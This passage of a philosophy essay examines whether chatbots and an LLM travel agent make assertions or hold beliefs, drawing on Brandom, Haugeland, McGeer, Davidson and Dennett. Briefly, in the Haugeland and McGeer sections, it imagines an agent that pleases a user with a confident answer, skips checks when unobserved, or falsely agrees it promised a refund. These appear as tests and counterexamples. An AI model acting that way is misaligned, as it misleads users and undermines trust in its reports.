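One view is that the message is an assertion made by someone other than the machine. A lawyer who writes to a tenant asserts things on her client's behalf, and Philip Nickel (2013) sought to attribute artificial speech to the people behind the machine. This proxy account suits the travel agent fairly well, since the booking firm put it there to tell customers about trains and is the one that customers would sue. The account is less convincing when someone asks a general chatbot to interpret a poem, since nobody at the company that made it needs to have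 a view of the poem. Sambrotta rejects it because ordinary conversations with chatbots rarely have an identifiable principal who is responsible for the content. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) argue that a machine might in some conditions perform speech acts of its own, because a speaker could have an objective in speaking without having a full-blown intention.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) propose that chatbots make proto-assertions. A toddler who says "dog" is doing something like asserting that there is a dog, though she couldn't defend the claim, and Williams and Bayne think we need a category for such cases regardless of chatbots. Sambrotta objects that the toddler has a partial grasp of inferential norms, while a model responds only to statistical ones. This objection is no stronger than the third premise of his argument, on which it relies. A more serious problem is that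 "proto" suggests a single scale from the toddler to the adult. The travel agent doesn't fit on that scale, because it can explain and defend its claim far better than a toddler can, but the toddler already minds being wrong, or at least being laughed at.

Fintan Mallory (2023) holds that users make believe that a chatbot is talking to them. He draws on Kendall Walton's observation that people can learn facts through pretence. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where Crotone is without having to believe that Italy is a boot. The user could likewise learn that her train is cancelled by pretending that the agent is telling her so. Sambrotta favours an account of this kind. He calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", because they have the form of assertions but no speaker who could take on the obligations. The account explains why the messages are useful,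 but it doesn't fit the user's attitude when a message is false, because she is not pretending when she complains that the agent misinformed her. A defender can say that her real complaint is against the firm, which brings back the proxy account.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. On their view, a network that has only learned to continue text fails the first condition. Further training for accuracy may give its outputs the right function, but the resulting model still fails the second condition. Sambrotta thinks that even meeting both conditions isn't enough unless the speaker really responds to inferential norms.

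Butlin and Viebahn's account is the most useful of the four for deciding new cases, because it identifies something that developers could change. A travel agent that kept a record of users' complaints, lost privileges when the complaints were justified and became more careful as a result would be a better candidate for assertion than a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh. The account also separates assertion from truth. Poibeau, who also draws on Brandom, makes the related point in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer to things successfully and still produce false or unstable statements about them, so an account of factuality must also cover commitment and accountability.

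### Caring about being right

The American philosopher John Haugeland would have thought none of this matters unless the speaker also cares. He wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) he explains why caring matters for thinking about objective facts. Suppose a scientist gets a measurement that her theory rules out. She can't accept both. She has to check the instruments and repeat the measurement, and if the conflict persists, she must be willing to give up the theory or, in the end, the whole way of working that produced it. If she could tolerate every conflict, nothing would count for her as finding out that she was wrong.

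Haugeland distinguishes this commitment from an obligation to other people. A press officer may defend her claims and withdraw those she can't defend, without caring whether any of them is true. She does well on Brandom's scorecard but lacks the commitment Haugeland requires.

Suppose the travel agent reads the operator's notice that the 18:10 train is cancelled, but a live map shows the train approaching the station. If the agent cared about being right, it would look for a third source instead of just repeating the notice, warn the user that the notice and the map conflict, and hold off booking if it could. If caring is a pattern in what a system will and won't tolerate, people can test for it, though a system might pass the tests without feeling anything. They can check whether the agent still investigates when doing so takes longer, when a confident answer would please the user more,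 and when nobody is likely to notice if it doesn't.

Haugeland required more than this pattern because he thought a scientist's understanding of herself is at stake in her work. It is hard to see what is at stake for an agent that starts again the next morning with the same weights, whatever happened to the user. But it is also doubtful that every speaker must have such a stake. The man who enlisted by taking the queen's shilling was committed to serving even if he never cared about the army, and a bored clerk who announces that a train is cancelled has still made a claim. Perhaps a practice of finding things out needs enough members who care, but can include others who don't. In that case, the agent's indifference would limit how far people should trust it when nobody is watching, but wouldn't by itself prevent it from holding commitments.

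### Attributions that change their object

So far the question has been whether the agent already has the status its users give it. Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have each argued that attributing beliefs and intentions to people also helps make the attributions true. McGeer treats everyday psychology as both a set of rules that people learn to live by and a theory that predicts what they do. Someone who says she intends to come to dinner knows that others will expect her, and she tries to turn up, partly so that they can keep making sense of her. Zawidzki calls the general process mindshaping, which includes imitation, teaching and enforcing norms. He thinks people can read each other's minds as well as they do because they have made those minds more alike.

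The children Golinkoff studied fit this view well. Adults treat a child as if she had made a claim, which helps her become someone who makes claims. If people come to hold commitments this way, then the fact that users treat the travel agent as committed too soon is not an objection to the idea that it can hold commitments.

The view extends to trained assistants in some respects. Developers describe the character they want an assistant to have and train it until its behaviour fits the description. Users also affect its behaviour within a conversation. If a user writes "You said you would get me there by eight", that sentence joins the text the network continues, and the assistant is likely to act more like something that made a promise. People have also written a great deal about how chatbots behave, and later models may be trained on some of it.

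But McGeer's dinner guest does much of the shaping herself. She remembers what she said, notices when she is about to fall short of it, and adjusts without a reminder. She can also reject a false attribution. Suppose a user wrongly claims that the agent promised a refund, and the agent apologises and agrees that it did. The user's claim has shaped the agent's behaviour, but a different claim would have done so just as well. The agent doesn't become answerable for its words this way, because what it actually said plays no part. It would be much closer to McGeer's guest if it checked its stored messages, politely told the user that it had promised no refund, and kept the promises it had made.

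## Davidson on interpretation and the assumption of rationality

Donald Davidson begins with a stranger trying to understand a speaker, rather than with people who train and correct one another, as Sellars and Brandom do. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he asks what the stranger would have to know to understand the speaker, and how she could find it out without a dictionary, a bilingual friend or any prior idea of what he thinks. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked a similar question about translation in 1960. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents Davidson's version as the problem of working out, from someone's behavior alone, what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter may also use facts about what goes on inside the person.

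Davidson's answer is also a theory of what beliefs are. He holds that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn about them. An infection, by contrast, can be present even if no test could reveal it. This makes him an interpretationist. Nobody has to do the interpreting, so a castaway whom no one ever meets can still have beliefs. Bruno Mölder, whose version of the view Beisecker (2017) discusses in *Whither Normativity?*, says that to believe something is to be "canonically ascribable" as believing it.

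### Solving for meaning and belief together

Suppose the interpreter is waiting on a railway platform in a country whose language she doesn't know, and a porter says "Gavo shen". He says it partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what he believes, and at the start she knows neither. If she knew what he believed, she could make a good guess at the meaning, and if she knew the meaning, she could tell what he believed.

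Davidson lets her begin with the attitude of holding a sentence true, which she can recognise before she understands a word. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that she may know the porter holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. She can, for instance, repeat his words and see whether he nods. Over a few days she records four sentences.

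| The porter's sentence | When he holds it true | Her first hypothesis: it is true if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Gavo shen | A train is at the platform | a train is here |
| Gavo luri | A train is pulling out | a train is leaving |
| Piku shen | A dog is on the platform | a dog is here |
| Ne piku shen | The platform has no dogs on it | no dog is here |

To get from the second column to the third, she has to assume that the porter is usually right about what is in front of him. If he were usually wrong, she could learn nothing about "Gavo shen" from the presence of a train. She also has to assume that he is largely consistent. She takes "ne" to mean "not" because he never holds "Piku shen" and "Ne piku shen" true at the same time. If she thought he was willing to contradict himself, she would have no reason to translate any of his words as "not". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's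 *Donald Davidson* calls these two parts of the principle of charity "correspondence" and "coherence".

Next she looks for structure. "Gavo" seems to apply to trains, "piku" to dogs, "shen" to things nearby and "luri" to things that are leaving. These few rules give truth conditions for sentences she hasn't heard yet. For example, she can predict that the porter will hold "Ne gavo luri" true when no train is leaving, and then test this. Davidson took the form of such a theory from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how a finite set of rules can determine when each of the infinitely many sentences of a formal language is true. Tarski defined truth by assuming that he could already translate the language. Davidson reverses this, using the understanding of truth he assumes we already have to arrive at a translation.

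One foggy morning the porter says "Gavo shen" when there is only a row of freight containers beyond the platform. The interpreter could decide that "gavo" covers containers as well as trains, or that the porter mistakenly believes a train has arrived. The porter then picks up a passenger's suitcase, walks to the edge of the platform, stops and says "Ne gavo shen". The containers haven't moved, so if "gavo" covered them he would have no reason to change his mind. The interpreter concludes that he mistook the containers for a train. Charity therefore allows her to attribute errors to him, provided they are understandable.

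The suitcase is also some evidence of what he wants. An action depends on belief and desire together, much as an utterance depends on belief and meaning. In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross therefore describes Davidson's evidence as which sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, and in what circumstances. If the porter would rather "Gavo shen" were true than "Piku shen", and she can see how he acts to bring it about, she can work on what he believes, wants and means at the same time.

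Gauker doubts that anyone could complete a theory of this kind, even for a familiar language. A German speaker who calls a family's prayers before meals their "Gewohnheit" may mean a habit or a custom. An interpreter has to choose by making a judgement about that family, because general rules about the word can't settle the choice. This is a serious objection to Davidson's hope of giving the meaning of every sentence by a theory of truth. But his conclusions about belief depend mainly on charity, and an interpreter who makes such choices case by case still has to assume that the speaker is mostly making sense.

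### Why Davidson thinks belief requires rationality

Davidson argues that an interpreter needs charity however much evidence she has. Suppose she thinks the porter believes that the express is late. To believe this, he must have many other beliefs, such as that trains run to a timetable and that a late train has not yet arrived. If he also seemed to think that the express had arrived an hour early, that trains were a kind of weather and that nothing followed from a train's being late, she would have no reason to say that his belief was about a late train, and she would look for a different interpretation. Davidson thinks that if every interpretation failed in this way, the porter would have no beliefs.

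He compares this with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Someone whose measurements violated this rule would check her ruler, and if the result persisted, she would doubt that she was measuring length at all. Davidson thinks that consistency and good inference have a similar role when we attribute beliefs. In "Mental Events" (1970) he calls this standard the "constitutive ideal of rationality".

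The argument shows, at best, that nobody could find out what a thoroughly irrational creature believed. Only interpretationism allows the further conclusion that the creature has no beliefs. A representationalist can reply that it might still have beliefs, written in its brain in a form that no observer of its behaviour could decipher. Davidson would answer that words and thoughts get their content from what speakers could make available to each other, so nothing could give those hidden states one content rather than another. People who think that causes inside the head can fix content by themselves will not accept this. The comparison with length won't persuade them either, since they regard consistency as usual among believers rather than as part of what belief is.

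### No strict laws, but real causes

Davidson uses the ideal of rationality to argue that psychology cannot become a science like physics. He denies that any strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, link mental descriptions to physical ones. Suppose scientists find a pattern in the host's brain that nearly always accompanies his belief that a train is cancelled. One evening they detect the pattern, but he tells a neighbour that the 18:10 is on time and sets off to meet it. An interpreter would conclude that he doesn't believe it is cancelled. The scientists could refine the pattern, but on Davidson's view they could never guarantee that the next case would fit, because what the host believes depends on what makes most sense of him as a whole, a standard that physical descriptions do not have to meet.

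Davidson does not base his conclusion on the interdependence of beliefs, and he notes that the concepts of physics are interdependent too. Brink (2012), in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism*, likewise argues that we cannot understand why Davidson denies such laws without considering the role he gives to rationality.

It may seem to follow that thoughts are outside the physical world or have no effect on it. Davidson draws the opposite conclusion. "Mental Events", which Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, relies on three principles. The first is that at least some mental events cause physical events or result from them. A sailor's decision may help to sink a battleship, and the sight of a ship may cause him to believe that one is approaching. The second is that wherever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law.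 The third is that no strict laws allow us to predict and explain mental events. The three seem inconsistent, but Davidson combines them as follows:

1. The host's decision to leave for the station caused his legs to move.
2. So some strict law covers the decision and the movement.
3. No strict law covers the decision when we describe it as a decision.
4. So it must have another description under which a strict law covers it, and Davidson argues that this must be a physical one.
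5. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so the decision is one.

The conclusion is about particular, dated events. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 was the event that destroyed Pompeii, although there is no law that eruptions destroy towns. Similarly, one decision to leave for the station may be identical with a particular brain event, although another such decision may be a brain event of a quite different kind. Davidson calls this view anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that all events are physical, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws cover mental events described as mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* stresses that neither half of the view was new. Davidson's innovation was to use the absence of laws as a premise in an argument that mental events are physical.

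The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that this leaves the mind with no causal role. If strict physical laws account for the movement of the host's legs, the fact that the brain event was also a decision seems to make no difference. Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask whether the decision had its effect as a mental or as a physical event. Many philosophers think this dismisses the question too quickly. They want to know whether the host would still have set off if the same brain event had not been that decision.

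The causal part of the theory helps with the word "because" in the travel agent's message, which Brandom's scorekeeping could not fully explain. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) Davidson observes that someone may have a good reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. He proposes that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. So the cancellation explains the agent's booking only if it helped cause the booking. But being a cause isn't enough. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His reason caused this, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson never found a general account of how a reason must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

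### What Davidson shares with Sellars

Sellars also thought that mental events have causes and that we cannot learn what anyone thinks from a description of those causes. McDowell (1998), in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, argues that he and Davidson make nearly the same claim. Sellars holds that the concepts we use to place a state in the space of reasons cannot be reduced to concepts that work in any other way. Davidson says the same of concepts that answer to the ideal of rationality. McDowell points out that Sellars's claim applies to any state with conceptual content, not only to knowledge, since Sellars uses the word "epistemic" even for thinking of a celestial city.

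McDowell thinks both men are distinguishing two ways of understanding an event. We can fit it into a regularity, as when a scientist explains why water boils sooner on a mountain, or into the life of someone who tries to think and act reasonably. In his view, Descartes tried to explain reasoning in the first way and so had to invent a special non-physical mechanism, which we don't need once we recognise both kinds of understanding. McDowell rejects one part of Davidson's case, the appeal to Quine's view that several translations may fit a speaker equally well with no fact to decide between them. He fears that this view makes people's thoughts seem less real than their bodies.

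McDowell sees the main difference between Sellars and Davidson in their accounts of meaning. Davidson takes "'Londres' stands for London" at face value, as relating a word to a city. Sellars denied that it states such a relation, as he did for "'Rot' means red", and brought in the city only indirectly, through rules about how people ought to use the word in relation to it. McDowell argues that Sellars had no need to deny the relation, because we understand "stands for" only through its part in determining when assertions are correct, so the relation already involves an "ought".

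This is a good reply to Sellars on the narrow point, but McDowell's account takes correct assertion for granted, while Sellars wanted to explain how anyone's words come under a standard of correctness. McDowell thinks no such explanation is needed, because speaking and thinking are ordinary parts of human life. That may be true of people, but it helps less with the travel agent, because whether its messages are assertions is one of the points in dispute.

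### People who reason badly

If believers must be largely rational, experiments on human reasoning might seem to show that people have few beliefs. The best-known come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983). They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable:

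- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second statement. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any A and B.

A charitable interpreter would first suspect a misunderstanding. Next to the second statement, the first may seem to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, in which case the students made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, and 57% still chose the conjunction. But the wording of a question can matter a great deal. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage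 were both over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When researchers asked instead how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake.

Davidson can accept that the remaining mistakes are real. To describe them, Tversky and Kahneman had to assume that the students knew what a bank teller is, understood "and", and sensibly believed that Linda sounds like a feminist. The experiments therefore show people with many sensible beliefs making a particular kind of mistake. But this defence is too easy if any amount of error is compatible with being "largely" rational, because Davidson's claim then rules out almost nothing.

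Stephen Stich raises a different objection in "Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?" (1985). He argues that experiments must settle how well people reason, and that no argument about the concept of belief can guarantee in advance that they reason well. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) he suggests another reason why we can't make sense of wildly irrational creatures. We describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with our own, so we can only make sense of creatures who are like us, including in their bad reasoning habits. The two accounts would give different results for an alien who reasoned perfectly in ways that no human could follow. Davidson's ideal would favour crediting it with beliefs, but on Stich's account we would struggle to describe any. Stich concludes that which states count as beliefs depends partly on who is describing them, which makes belief a less useful concept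 for science.

Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), weakens the standard instead of rejecting it, because no physical thing could keep all its beliefs consistent. A truth table that tested 138 logically independent beliefs for consistency would have 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need longer than the age of the universe. Cherniak therefore requires a believer to make *some* of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants, and to remove *some* of the inconsistencies that arise. A traveller who knew that the 18:10 was cancelled and never drew any conclusion from it would fail this test, but one who only forgot that her seat reservation was now useless could pass. Cherniak doesn't say how many inferences are enough, but an exact number would be suspicious, since belief probably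 has no sharp boundary.

Beisecker thinks this discussion starts in the wrong place. Drawing on Sellars, he says that believers need not reason well as long as standards of reasoning properly apply to them. People regularly break these standards because they haven't yet learned them or ignore them, and the difference affects whether we teach or blame them. Like McGeer and Zawidzki, he thinks that people make sense to each other largely because of training, so interpretation produces their rationality and doesn't have to presuppose it.

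Beisecker's approach handles the Linda case more naturally than counting mistakes does, because most students can see that the rule applies to what they said once a teacher explains it. But Beisecker then has to say which systems are subject to the standards, and he suggests that we rarely credit a system with a full mental life if it repeatedly fails to meet a standard and never adjusts. So a consistent machine that never responded to correction could satisfy Davidson's charity but fail Beisecker's test, while an erratic machine that learned from criticism might pass Beisecker's test without satisfying charity.

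### The manufactured man and Turing's test

Davidson discussed artificial minds himself. In "The Material Mind" (1973) he imagines that scientists know everything about the physics of the human brain and have used it to build a man, called Art, out of synthetic materials. Art looks and behaves like anyone else, and his builders can explain each of his movements in physical terms. Davidson argues that they would still have to interpret him as they would any other man. They could not work out what he meant by his words from physics alone, because no strict laws connect physical descriptions to beliefs.

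Davidson's "Turing's Test" (1990) is about a machine that only converses. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a computer and a person and try to tell which is which. Davidson does not object to machines as such. He says that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what persons can be made of and still regard his friend as a person. He objects that the test leaves out too much outward evidence, not that it relies on outward evidence alone.

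Davidson simplifies the test by removing the human competitor. The interrogator now questions one machine and has to decide whether it thinks. Suppose it writes good English, gives relevant answers and seems to know a lot about the world. This can't be an accident, so someone's thought must lie behind the answers. But it might be the thought of a programmer, who knew how words relate to things and gave the machine only rules for relating words to one another. The interrogator can't rule this out because all she sees is text. She needs to watch how the machine's words vary with events that she can observe too.

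Davidson therefore lets the interrogator see the machine respond to its surroundings. Even then, he says, its present behaviour may not be enough. A machine with a camera might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog appears, without ever having dealt with a dog before. He asks us to imagine a person who has learned the word "dog" only from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. When this person first sees a dog and calls it a "dog", he makes a mistake, because what he means by the word depends on what he learned it from, so his word applies to cogs.

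### Swampman and the need for a history

Davidson had already used a more extreme case in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English and goes on writing what look like philosophy papers. Davidson says that Swampman recognises nobody, because he has never met anyone, that his sounds have no meaning, and that he has no thoughts, although no observer could tell him from the original.

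This conclusion is hard to reconcile with radical interpretation. If the interpreter on the platform met Swampman instead of the porter, she would find that he held sentences true in the right circumstances, acted sensibly and corrected his mistakes. She would soon have an excellent theory of his beliefs. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* argues that Davidson holds two incompatible accounts of meaning. Davidson also seems to treat Swampman differently from Art, though Art also has no past on the day his builders finish him.

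One way to reduce the conflict is to count a speaker's history as part of what a fully informed interpreter would know. This has the awkward result that an interpreter could have all the evidence that speakers normally use and still be wrong about whether someone has a mind. Another way is to say that Swampman starts to acquire thoughts as he deals with people and things, so that the interpreter is wrong about him on his first morning but right some weeks later. This is also awkward, because Swampman would go from having no thoughts to having them without any noticeable change in what he does.

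Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, argues that Davidson draws too strong a conclusion from missing history. He imagines a replica assembled by chance in a sandstorm and accepts that it cannot think about Plato, because nothing connects it with him. But he says it could still understand what a leg is, since a leg is whatever does a certain job for an animal, and could do mathematics as well as anyone. On his view, the replica would lack some concepts because it lacks causal connections, but it could still think. Davidson would reply that even "leg" and "animal" need some connection with things in the world. Kuczynski answers that if this were so, we should stop defining intelligence as skill with propositions, because the replica would obviously be intelligent. His mathematics example is stronger, since it is hard to say which physical things someone must have encountered to think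 about prime numbers. But his appeal to what is obvious will not persuade anyone who shares Davidson's view of Swampman.

### Triangulation

History alone also doesn't settle what a word is about. When a child sees a train and says "train", the causes of her word include the train, the light it reflects, the pattern on her retina and the activity in her brain. Davidson asks why her word is about the train and not about another link in this causal chain. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* identifies answering this question as the first of two purposes for which he introduces triangulation.

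The triangle consists of the child, an adult and the train. The adult notices that the child makes similar sounds when trains arrive. The adult also responds to trains, and the two respond to each other's responses. The causes of their responses include the train in both cases, but the child's retina only in hers, since the adult never sees it. On Davidson's account, the child's word is therefore about the train. Without the adult, there would be no reason to pick out one link in the chain of causes as the object of her word.

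The second purpose is to explain how someone could have the idea of being wrong. Davidson thinks a believer must grasp the difference between what she believes and what is so, and that she can learn this only by comparing her responses with another person's. If a child says "train" at a passing bus and the adult shakes his head, she can begin to learn that calling something a train doesn't make it one. Davidson concludes that only creatures with language have beliefs. Many people will think he requires too much, since a dog that barks at the wrong tree seems to believe the cat is up there without having any idea of belief.

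Triangulation also seems unable to explain error. If two creatures respond differently to the same bus, the difference doesn't make either of them wrong. In *Triangular Normativity?*, Lynch takes up McDowell's charge that Davidson's causal account of thought leaves out its norms, and concludes that triangulation cannot supply them. Brandom's appeal to sanctions faces a similar difficulty. Triangulation may still be necessary for thought, as Davidson believed, even if it doesn't explain where standards of correctness come from.

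### From a text model to an agent that acts

A language model that people meet only through a chat window is almost in the position of the machine in Davidson's simplified test. Its users see fluent, relevant text but cannot watch it respond to anything other than text. Davidson's suspicion about the programmer applies here to the people who wrote the training text. They had ridden on trains and waited for them, and the knowledge behind the model's sentences may be theirs. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false in a derivative way, because of the model's design. Davidson could accept this and still deny that the model itself means anything.

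Triangulation supports the same verdict, with some uncertainty. The nearest thing that the user and the model both respond to is the text on the screen. The causal chain goes further back, through the writers of the training text, to trains. But if the 18:10 train broke down this evening, a model with no access to news would keep producing the same sentences about it, so the user could never observe the model responding to the train.

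The travel agent is better placed. When the operator cancels a train, the agent changes its plans within minutes, and the user can go to the station to see whether the agent was right. If she writes that the 18:10 is at the platform, the agent can check the timetable again, ask whether she is looking at the delayed 17:40 and change the booking if she isn't. Both are then responding to the same train and to each other's responses. The agent's access to the train is indirect, but Davidson says the details of the sense organs don't matter, and that a blind person perceives the same things as a sighted one. He also thinks having thoughts is a matter of degree.

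The agent's history is the weaker part of the case. Most of what it can do with the word "train" comes from text, and its dealings with tonight's train usually leave its weights unchanged. Developers could change this by training it further on real bookings, so that cancelled trains and missed connections helped shape how it uses the word. Suppose they did, and a random process elsewhere happened to produce a file with exactly the same weights. The two systems would book the same seats and send the same messages. On Davidson's view, only the first could mean trains by "train" on its first evening at work, just as only Davidson, not Swampman, could greet his friends.

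## Dennett on treating a system as a rational agent

Davidson's interpreter wants to understand a speaker, whereas Daniel Dennett begins with someone who only wants to predict what a thing will do next. The thing need not speak, and his first example is a chess-playing computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", that a person playing chess against a computer can use to predict its next move.

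| Side | Pieces |
|---|---|
| White | king g1, rook e1, pawns f2, g2, h2 |
| Black | king g8, bishop b1, pawns f7, g7, h7 |

White has 19 legal moves. The rook can capture the bishop without losing anything in return, or it can go to e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace every electrical change in the machine until a move appeared on the screen, but nobody would do this to win a game. The physical stance is more useful when the machine isn't working, since it lets her predict that an unplugged computer won't make a move.

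Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it. Suppose the program's instructions are to take any undefended piece, and to look for checkmate only if no piece is undefended. Anyone who has read these instructions will predict that the rook takes the bishop.

Someone who takes the *intentional stance* asks what the best move is, given the goal of winning, the rules, and the program's information about the board. With this program, she will wrongly predict checkmate. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine malfunctions, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the design is poor. Dennett accepted that risk because he thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them as rational players.

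### Where "ought" comes in

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do what it ought to do to get what it wants, given what it believes.

His more specific rule for the second step is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. People in a lecture room could count how many of them wear glasses, but few have any reason to, so we don't assume they know the number. By contrast, the travel agent's purpose is to get the user to Leeds, and it has received the notice about the 18:10, so it ought to believe that the train is cancelled. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist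 mostly of true beliefs. If the agent wrongly believes that the 18:10 will run, perhaps it read a timetable that was correct that morning.

The procedure resembles Davidson's principle of charity, but Dennett also explains why the assumption of rationality usually works. Natural selection tends to produce animals that respond sensibly to their surroundings, and engineers try to build machines that do the same.

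The word "ought" can express an expectation, as in "The 19:05 ought to arrive by eight", or a standard. Dennett's predictor uses it in both ways. She works out what it would be right for the system to believe, then expects the system to believe it. Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He can make this bet without knowing how mathematicians calculate, because he knows the right answer and expects them to be able and willing to give it. Since the prediction assumes their ability, its success doesn't explain that ability. Dennett says that a psychologist who relies on such predictions has taken out a loan of intelligence, and must repay it by finding mechanisms that produce intelligent behaviour without being intelligent themselves.

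Dennett also doesn't lower the standard of rationality to match what people actually do. If weak chess players made three illegal moves in an average game without noticing, we wouldn't say they were playing a different game whose rules allow three illegal moves. Likewise, someone who resists an obvious consequence of her own beliefs can't defend herself by pointing out that people often do the same.

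### What makes an attribution true

In 1971 Dennett avoided saying that chess computers *really* have beliefs. He said that one can predict what they will do by attributing beliefs to them, and that the predictions are the same if one prefers to call these "belief-analogues". By 1981 he held the bolder view that there is nothing more to really having a belief than meeting two conditions. Attributing beliefs and desires to the system must predict its behaviour reliably and in many different situations, and the belief in question must be part of the most predictive interpretation.

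This definition seems to count everything as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, in which case it does exactly what a rational agent would do. Dennett replies that these attributions don't give us any predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

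Dennett credits Robert Nozick with a more serious worry, that people might be believers only from the point of view of observers with limited minds. Martians might be able to predict everything we do by calculating the movements of particles, without treating us as believers. Dennett answers with a contest between a Martian and a human being. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, repeat the caller's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and ask him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the entire journey, including a moment when the driver brakes to avoid a collision. Without the idea of belief, the Martian could not understand how the human predicted this from so little information.

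The Martian would also miss what different events have in common. A stockbroker can order 500 shares by telephone with countless different movements of the fingers and throat, and nearly all of them have the same effect on the market. Someone could predict each movement and still miss this real pattern. Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

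Dennett distinguishes this fact about behaviour from a claim about the brain. Fodor thought there must be sentences in the head corresponding to a person's beliefs. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of this to turn out true, but he regarded it as a further hypothesis about what produces the pattern, and he held that people would still have beliefs if it proved false.

### A pattern with exceptions

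Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what he means by a pattern using black and white dots. Here is a small example of the kind he has in mind:

■■■■■■■■■■□□□□□□□□□□■■■■□■■■■■□□□□□□□■□□

Dennett says that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, instead of listing the colour of each of 40 dots, one could say "ten black, then ten white, twice over, except for dots 25 and 38".

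With 40 dots there is little to save. Dennett used frames of 900 dots, which he had a computer print with the same stripes but different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A standard formula from information theory gives the average cost of recording only the exceptions, where n is the proportion of dots that the noise has changed:

bits = 900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)]

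| Noise | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Stating the rule about stripes takes a few more bits. At 25% noise the description is still shorter than the full list, and someone who bets that each dot will follow the rule wins three times out of four. At 50% the description is no shorter than the full list, and Dennett says there is no longer a pattern, although the same program printed the frame. Martínez and a co-author have since refined this test using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

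On this view, beliefs are part of a short description of behaviour. "It wants to get her to Leeds by eight and believes that the 18:10 is cancelled" covers the booking, the message and much of what the travel agent will do next, and is far shorter than a record of every step. Such a description will sometimes be wrong, but we accept this because a more accurate one would take much longer to use.

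Dennett's best illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens, so anyone who knows it and the present state can calculate the future perfectly. Yet one can build a chess-playing computer out of these cells, and an observer who recognises it as a chess player can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through several hundred thousand steps.

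In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) had already imagined intelligent robots living in the Game of Life. They know its rule and its initial state, but they can only simulate their world more slowly than it runs, so they can't use physics to predict each other. McCarthy thinks that to compete or cooperate they would have to attribute beliefs and purposes to each other. His example strengthens Dennett's case because any creature, human or not, would face the same difficulty if it had to predict other complex creatures from inside the same world.

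### How much a thermostat believes

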